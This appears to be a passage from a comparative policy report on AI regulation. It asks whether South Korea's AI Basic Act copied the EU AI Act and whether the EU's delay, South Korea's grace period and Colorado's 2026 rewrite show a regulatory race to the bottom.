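Countries may also differ less in practice than the legal form of their rules suggests. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". None of Japan's 25 provisions in the dataset is binding, so a count of binding rules may understate the pressure on Japanese companies.

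In December 2025, the regulatory research company Cullen International reported similar results from a smaller survey. Only three of 14 jurisdictions had adopted comprehensive AI legislation. The others had voluntary frameworks, sector-specific rules or proposals still under debate.

### Did South Korea copy the EU?

Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, wrote that Canada, Brazil and South Korea had modelled their AI bills on the EU's. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also places South Korea's finished law in a line that began with the EU AI Act and continued with Colorado's.

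Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, in *Korea’s New AI Law*, reject this account and call the similarities "merely superficial". They point out that the National Assembly combined 19 Korean proposals into one Act that both promotes and regulates the AI industry. The Act has no outright bans and does not require outside bodies to certify high-impact systems. They think it has more in common with US executive orders that promote AI.

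Min reached a similar conclusion from the draft decree. Min noted that the government had renamed its "National AI Committee" the "National AI Strategy Committee", and took the new name as a sign that economic growth mattered more than oversight.

The two sides partly address different questions. Park was writing about where the bills came from, whereas Lee-Makiyama and colleagues mostly compare how demanding the finished laws are. A country can borrow the structure of a foreign law but impose much lighter duties. Holzinger and Knill similarly argue that learning from abroad often produces a mixture of foreign and domestic ideas, and sometimes no change at all.

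South Korea probably borrowed some of its law from the EU's, which had been publicly debated for years. Both laws attach their main duties to a list of sensitive uses, and the lists overlap on hiring, loans, education and biometrics. Of the 20 jurisdictions in the mapping, 17 define general-purpose AI or a type of it, but only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold to decide which models they cover.

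South Korea probably learned from the EU, but on human oversight their texts share little beyond the general idea. South Korea's exemption for human review widened the gap between their plain means from 1.14 at the end of 2024 to 1.43 in December 2026.

Data protection law is a better example of convergence. According to Park, many other jurisdictions, including US states, adopted versions of the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions. China introduced a right to refuse such decisions in 2021, and South Korea did so in 2024. In the wider comparison for December 2026, which adds data protection law, the spread among the EU, China and South Korea is 0.12, compared with 1.05 for their AI laws on paper.

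Looking at those three alone exaggerates the trend, however, because every other jurisdiction in the comparison still scores zero on this measure.

### Is there a race to the bottom?

The case for a race rests on a run of decisions to loosen rules within about a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | South Korea plans a grace period for fines |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying the high-risk rules |
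| December 2025 | The White House issues an executive order against state AI laws |
| April 2026 | xAI sues Colorado, and a court pauses enforcement of the state's 2024 law |
| May 2026 | EU institutions agree on the delay, and Colorado replaces its law |
| July 2026 | The EU's delay becomes law |

South Korea's plan came two months before the European Commission's formal proposal, so the South Korean government could not have been reacting to that proposal, although it may have followed the earlier debate in Europe.

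#### The EU's delay

Unfinished standards are the best-documented reason for the EU's delay. In the amending law, the EU explains the delay without mentioning any other country's rules. Danish Standards, a standards body, gives the same account in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European Commission originally wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, which would have made little sense if its only aim was to match lighter rules abroad.

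Late standards don't explain the whole amendment, though. A company doesn't need a technical standard to train its staff, yet lawmakers permanently softened the AI literacy duty. They justified this in the recitals by citing the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. The European Commission also warned that delays in preparing for the rules could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. Such worries can come from competition with other countries, but also from complaints by domestic companies.

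#### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's government twice refused to relax its AI rules as far as the EU later did. In September, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* that the ministry had resisted demands for a moratorium and offered a grace period for fines instead. In December, Yoo reported that it had again rejected calls to suspend the duties. A government determined to undercut its competitors could have accepted those calls.

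The ministry likened the grace period to a moratorium, but domestic explanations are strong here too. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the government had about 13 months to prepare the secondary rules and institutions the Act needed but did not do enough in that time. The "minimum regulation" approach the International Trade Administration describes is a domestic policy choice and does not by itself show that South Korea was responding to another jurisdiction's law.

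#### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado is the most complicated case because a lawsuit, federal pressure and local politics all pushed in the same direction. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the department's involvement as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the December 2025 executive order.

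Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend deadlines in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 27 April, a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the law. The governor signed the replacement law on 14 May.

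The lawsuit may have sped up the rewrite, but it can't be the only cause. The law firm Jenner & Block wrote in a late-April alert that the case might lead Colorado to push back the start date "once again", so the state had already postponed its law before xAI sued. The firm also described the attorney general as already sceptical of the Act.

The lawsuit also had little to do with human review. The Justice Department objected to the 2024 law's rules on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that they forced companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The legislature dropped the duty of care that the department challenged, but kept the right to human review and defined it in more detail.

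Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* links Colorado to other jurisdictions most directly. The law firm writes that concerns about overregulation led to a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the changes. The firm also says that federal efforts against state laws and the EU's May 2026 agreement on a delay, among other actions, reflected those concerns.

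The dates don't fit this account very well. The EU institutions reached their agreement the same month Colorado's governor signed the new law, after the committee had finished its work, so the agreement can't have prompted the committee. The European Commission's November proposal could have influenced it, but Goodwin quotes no Colorado legislator who gave the EU's delay as a reason, so the link remains the law firm's interpretation.

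#### Federal pressure and the "AI race"

The federal government has openly linked state AI rules to international competition. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) write that the Trump administration is concerned that state regulation could stop the country from winning "the AI race". This race to build and use better technology is different from a race between governments to weaken their rules, although it could cause one.

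Federal pressure on Colorado is closer to imposition than to regulatory competition. Colorado's legislature faced a lawsuit from a more powerful government, and there is no sign that it was trying to undercut Texas or South Korea. If the same pressure made several states loosen their laws at once, average strictness would fall, but the states would be responding to the federal government rather than to each other.

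The changes also only partly match the theory of regulatory competition. As the theory predicts, Colorado dropped operator duties such as risk management programmes but kept the developer's duty to provide documents. The EU's treatment of machinery also fits, because it keeps the design duty but not the operator duty. The theory does not fit most other regulated products, for which the Commission may limit the design duty but may not change the operator duty.

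A hidden race is still possible. Few governments would admit to weakening a protection to attract companies, so the lack of such admissions is weak evidence against a race. South Korea's Act also requires regular reviews against international standards, according to Lee-Makiyama and colleagues, which gives the country a formal way to react to other countries' rules. These reviews could lead to stricter rules as easily as to weaker ones.

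### Oversight duties that survived or grew

The strongest evidence against a race to the bottom is that the EU kept the AI Act's core requirements when it amended the law, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses. The EU did postpone some duties, and FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight among them.

Goodwin argues that Colorado's new law is "far from a deregulatory measure". The new law removes the 2024 law's exemption for many banks. It also covers software that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, a lower threshold than the 2024 law's "substantial factor". Neither change appears in the codebook because its coverage row counts only areas of life.

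Legislators and regulators have also written new oversight duties for particular sectors, such as Arizona's rule on insurance denials and Brazil's rule for doctors. The scores leave out these sectoral rules, and an average that included them might have risen. According to Goodwin, federal pressure has not slowed the passage of state AI laws.

Goodwin sees a shift, inside and outside the United States, from broad AI laws to rules aimed at specific harms. This fits much of the evidence better than a race does. Colorado dropped its general risk management requirements, while US states and Brazil's medical council wrote strict rules for medical decisions.

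The shift would still leave some people worse off. In Arizona, a doctor must now judge a patient's case before an insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, but this rule does not help job applicants. If legislators use sectoral rules instead of general ones, people's protection will depend on whether a rule covers the type of decision they face.

### A check outside the sample

Vietnam and Kazakhstan provide a rough check on the pattern, since neither is in the comparison or the twenty-jurisdiction mapping. Kazakhstan's president signed a general AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one that December. Both laws sort AI systems by risk and took effect in early 2026, while the EU was working on its delay.

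These risk-based laws are evidence against a simple worldwide race to the bottom, because a government competing to have the lightest rules would have little reason to adopt one. They fit better with countries converging on the form of their laws. Only scoring the oversight provisions clause by clause could show whether the laws also bring countries closer in strictness.
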